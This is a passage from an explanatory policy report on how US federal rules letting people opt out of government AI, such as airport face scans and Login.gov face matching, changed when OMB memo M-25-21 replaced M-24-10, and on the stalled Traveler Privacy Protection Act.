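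That wording would have made it hard for GSA to claim the exception for AI used solely against fraud, although the entry also lists protection from identity fraud as a purpose. In its public entry, GSA neither claims the exception nor mentions an opt-out. The entry lists only each use's purpose, stage of development and classification.

In October 2023, well before M-24-10, GSA announced that Login.gov users who did not want face matching would get another online option, possibly a live video call, according to Government Executive's *Login.gov to add facial recognition tech* (2023). MeriTalk's *GSA Expanding Login.gov With Facial Recognition Tech* reported that GSA also promised in-person checks at local post offices.

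There is better evidence for the post office option than for the video call, which GSA had not settled on when it made the promise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that GSA had completed a pilot of in-person identity checks in March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov’s persistent technical issues*. A completed pilot shows that the process could work, but not that every applicant had a post office nearby that offered it or that the website presented it as clearly as the selfie.

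Users of Login.gov are more likely than patients in REACH VET to realize that something is checking them, because the website asks for a photo. But whether they also learn that a post office could do the check instead depends on what the page offers at that moment.

GSA shared control of this choice with the agencies that use Login.gov. When GSA made face matching generally available in October 2024, it kept its older ways of checking identity, which did not involve a remote face scan. But it let agencies require a stricter standard, which Government Executive (2024) described as easiest to meet with a biometric. An agency that did so could rule out the older online options for its applicants and leave the post office as the main way to avoid the scan. Whether a human alternative was practicable on Login.gov therefore depended partly on which benefit someone was applying for and how far they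 lived from a participating post office.

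## What M-25-21 removed and what protects the opt-out now

The opt-out rule was binding for 123 days, from 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which has no general opt-out. Where people can still decline federal AI, as travelers can at the airport, that option now depends mostly on the policy of the agency that runs the system.

### How the rule ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but M-24-10 stayed in force because it also rested on statutes. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. For the last 70 of the 123 days the opt-out rule was in effect, agencies knew that a rewrite was coming and had little reason to hire or retrain people to provide a human alternative.

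In a March letter, the ACLU (2025) and other civil society groups asked the administration to keep the memo's safeguards, arguing that Trump had established precursors to them in his first term. That argument was weakest for the opt-out, because it came from the Biden administration's Blueprint.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and ended the opt-out rule on 3 April 2025. Russell Vought, the new OMB director, issued it. An AI use with a full one-year extension under the old memo had until 1 December 2025 to comply, 242 days after the rule ended. Unless the agency complied early, the rule never applied to that use, or to any use with a shorter extension that ran past 3 April.

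M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put its safeguards in place. During that year, an agency could drop an opt-out it had set up under M-24-10 without yet having an appeal process under M-25-21.

### What the new memo requires

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for the staff who operate the AI, human oversight, appeals, and public feedback. The table compares the parts of the two memos that matter most to someone who wants a human to handle their case.

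| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Only a condition for exempt pilots, "when possible" |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable, with other human oversight as the fallback | Required "when appropriate" |
| Notice to the people affected | Required, before the AI acts where feasible, and again after an adverse decision | Not among the seven practices |
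| Public involvement | Agencies consult affected communities, including about opt-outs | Agencies let users and the public send feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Grounds for a waiver | Greater overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, plus two extra grounds for opt-outs | Greater overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

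Under the pilot provision, a person may have a better chance of refusing an experimental system than a permanent one. An agency can run a small, short trial without the seven practices if, among other conditions, people can opt into and out of it when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Once the agency adopts the tool for everyone, the seven practices apply and that condition no longer does.

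M-25-21 keeps a trace of the old clause in its list of things that can make AI risky, which includes using AI where people reasonably expect that a human "is or should be primarily responsible" for a decision. A similar expectation made an opt-out especially critical under M-24-10, but now it is something for the agency to consider. The new memo also encourages agencies to develop their own practices and leaves them free to offer an opt-out.

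### Whether the face scan is high-impact AI

The seven practices apply only to "high-impact AI", a category that merges M-24-10's rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. To qualify, the AI's output must still be "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect, but three changes make it easier to exclude the airport face scan from the category.

M-24-10 named transportation among the critical services that AI could affect. M-25-21 refers to "critical government resources or services" without giving examples. This makes it a little harder to argue that the definition covers CAT-2, but the definition still includes effects on privacy and civil liberties.

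The list of presumed uses changed more. The old entry on identifying people by face in publicly accessible spaces was unclear about whether it covered one-to-one comparison. The new entry covers only "one-to-many identification", which includes Touchless ID but not CAT-2. Another entry covers control of access to government facilities, but an airport's departure area is not obviously a government facility.

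M-25-21 also narrows the list by applying its presumption only where the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. The list no longer covers systems that merely have a significant influence on the decision. An agency whose officers treat a risk score as one factor among many can now argue more strongly that the score is not covered. However, an officer's involvement does not by itself exempt the system, because the memo allows AI to be labeled high-impact with or without human oversight.

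If DHS labels CAT-2 high-impact in its inventory, TSA has to test it, assess its effects and provide appeals where appropriate, but M-25-21 does not require TSA to let travelers decline the photo. An agency could therefore fully meet the April 2026 deadline without offering any opt-outs.

### Whether an appeal can replace an opt-out

The administration justifies the new memo by saying that agencies should "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" and keep safeguards in proportion to the risk. Reducing paperwork is a weak reason to remove the opt-out, because an agency that found an opt-out impracticable didn't need a waiver. M-25-21 also kept much heavier procedures, including impact assessments, central tracking of waivers and yearly certification that each waiver is still valid.

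Staffing is a better argument for dropping the opt-out. Suppose software handles a million applications a year and refuses 50,000 of them. Staff would have at most 50,000 appeals to review. If one applicant in ten opts out at the start, staff must handle 100,000 cases, most of which the software would probably have decided correctly. With appeals, staff spend their time on people who believe something went wrong. But the extra work depends on how many people opt out, and at one in a hundred it would be only 10,000 cases. M-24-10 also required an opt-out only where practicable and allowed a waiver for undue hardship. Concern about staff workload could justify a narrow opt-out rule, but it is a poor reason to drop the rule where a human alternative takes almost no extra resources.

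The case for an opt-out is that people can use it before their photo is taken, whereas an appeal can reverse a decision but cannot undo the taking of the photo. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports that a 2019 breach of a CBP face-matching pilot compromised about 184,000 images of travelers, at least 19 of which ended up on the dark web. A traveler who had declined the photo would have had no image in that system to lose, and no appeal could have helped the others. M-25-21 does not treat this as a risk from the use of AI, because it limits that term to risks that affect the outcome of a decision and expressly excludes the privacy and security of data that goes into a model.

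TSA would answer that it overwrites its photos, so there is little to undo. Cope and Ladun report that the inspector general found a privacy weakness, which makes that answer less reassuring. On the accuracy of the match, the airport example supports the administration's position. If the software fails to match a traveler, an officer looks again within seconds, which is about as good as an appeal can get. The benefit the opt-out adds is that travelers can avoid being photographed at the podium.

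An opt-out adds less when software analyzes a file the agency already holds, because a successful appeal can correct much of the harm. But people have to know there is something to appeal, and M-25-21 dropped the requirement to tell them about adverse decisions. Dropping it probably weakens appeals more than the words "when appropriate" do.

Some harm happens before a person can appeal, and an appeal cannot give back time spent in detention. ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces on the street. EPIC (2025) and other groups objected in a November letter that ICE allows no opt-out and that agents can apparently treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status, even against contrary evidence. ICE keeps each photo for 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. M-24-10 would probably not have helped, since ICE could easily have called an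 opt-out impracticable during a street stop. People who object to this use of AI need a limit on when agents may scan faces at all.

### The DHS directive

DHS's September 2023 Directive 026-11 let US citizens decline some uses of face recognition and barred the department from using the technology as the sole basis for civil enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. The directive did not depend on M-24-10, so it could have preserved citizens' right to refuse after OMB rescinded the memo.

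It is doubtful that the DHS directive remained in force. It was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards. DHS officials called the removal routine website maintenance, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. That explanation is harder to accept because DHS did not tell the staff of PCLOB, the federal oversight board, whether the directive still applied. The staff recommended that DHS restore and affirm the directive or issue a similar one.

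Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reported on a lawsuit in which Illinois and Chicago alleged that DHS had rescinded the directive on or before 14 February. In February 2026 WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS had removed department-wide limits on face recognition before it approved Mobile Fortify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Those records and the department's silence make it likely that the directive no longer binds anyone.

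The directive was also weaker in practice than on paper. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) noted that the DHS chief privacy officer had failed to carry out the directive's required review of TSA's face recognition.

### The Traveler Privacy Protection Act

A statute would be harder to remove than a memo or a directive. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced S. 1691 with two colleagues from each party on 8 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) goes further than M-24-10 did at the airport, because for most travelers it would replace the opt-out with an opt-in:

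- **Ordinary travelers** would show an identity document to an officer, and TSA could scan a face only after the traveler expressly agreed, each time. Standing in line would not count as agreeing.
- **Members of trusted traveler programs**, such as PreCheck, would get the scan unless they opted out.

TSA would have to tell both groups about their choice through signs and spoken announcements, which would address the main failing that travelers reported in the Algorithmic Justice League's survey. It could not give people who avoided the scan extra screening or worse treatment. It could keep a photo from a one-to-one check only until it had verified the traveler's identity, and data from a one-to-many check for up to 24 hours after the scheduled departure, with an exception for testing. One gap in the bill is that its ban on notices that steer people toward one method covers only notices for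 trusted travelers.

EPIC, the ACLU, Fight for the Future and the Project on Government Oversight supported the bill, according to EPIC (2025). The original 2023 version would have banned TSA's face recognition unless Congress expressly authorized it. Some privacy advocates were less happy with the newer text. Papers, Please!'s *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) warned that it could give TSA its first arguable statutory basis for requiring passengers to identify themselves. The warning has some support in the bill's requirement that TSA "shall perform identity verification". But that duty falls on TSA, and the bill also provides for passengers who arrive without acceptable identification, so it does not clearly require everyone to carry a document.

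Airlines, airports and biometrics companies opposed the bill. Their trade groups predicted longer lines and estimated that restricting face recognition would force TSA to spend nearly 75 percent of its budget on its workforce, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. Readers would need to know the share TSA already spends on staff to tell how much the bill would add. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with TSA's position that declining a scan causes no delay. The groups have a stronger point about the default. A few refusals an hour take little time, but under an opt-in many travelers who don't mind the camera might never bother to agree, and asking each of them would take time.

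The Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up the bill on 30 July 2025 but dropped it from the agenda that morning. Two days earlier, AAAE, an association of airport executives, had urged its members in an *Action Alert* (2025) to ask their senators to oppose the bill. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said some members had questions and that work on the bill would continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). Cruz had been one of the twelve senators who asked for an investigation of TSA's face scans eight months earlier.

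Republican aides alleged that TSA had helped organize the opposition. Asked whether the agency had been raising concerns behind the scenes, Kennedy replied that "the long answer is hell yes", according to Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*. This is weak evidence of how much TSA did, because the aides spoke anonymously and Kennedy was promoting his own bill. If the allegation is true, the agency whose policy preserves travelers' opt-out was working to keep it from becoming law.

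In September 2026, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) still showed the bill in committee, with no recorded action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Other bills would restrict the technology more broadly. H.R. 3782 would prohibit the federal government from using face recognition to verify identity, which would affect Login.gov as well as airports. Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that lawmakers also revived a proposed moratorium in September 2026 on federal biometric systems that Congress has not explicitly authorized. These proposals deal with biometrics, so they would not give a veteran the right to decline a suicide-risk score or restore the general opt-out in M-24-10.
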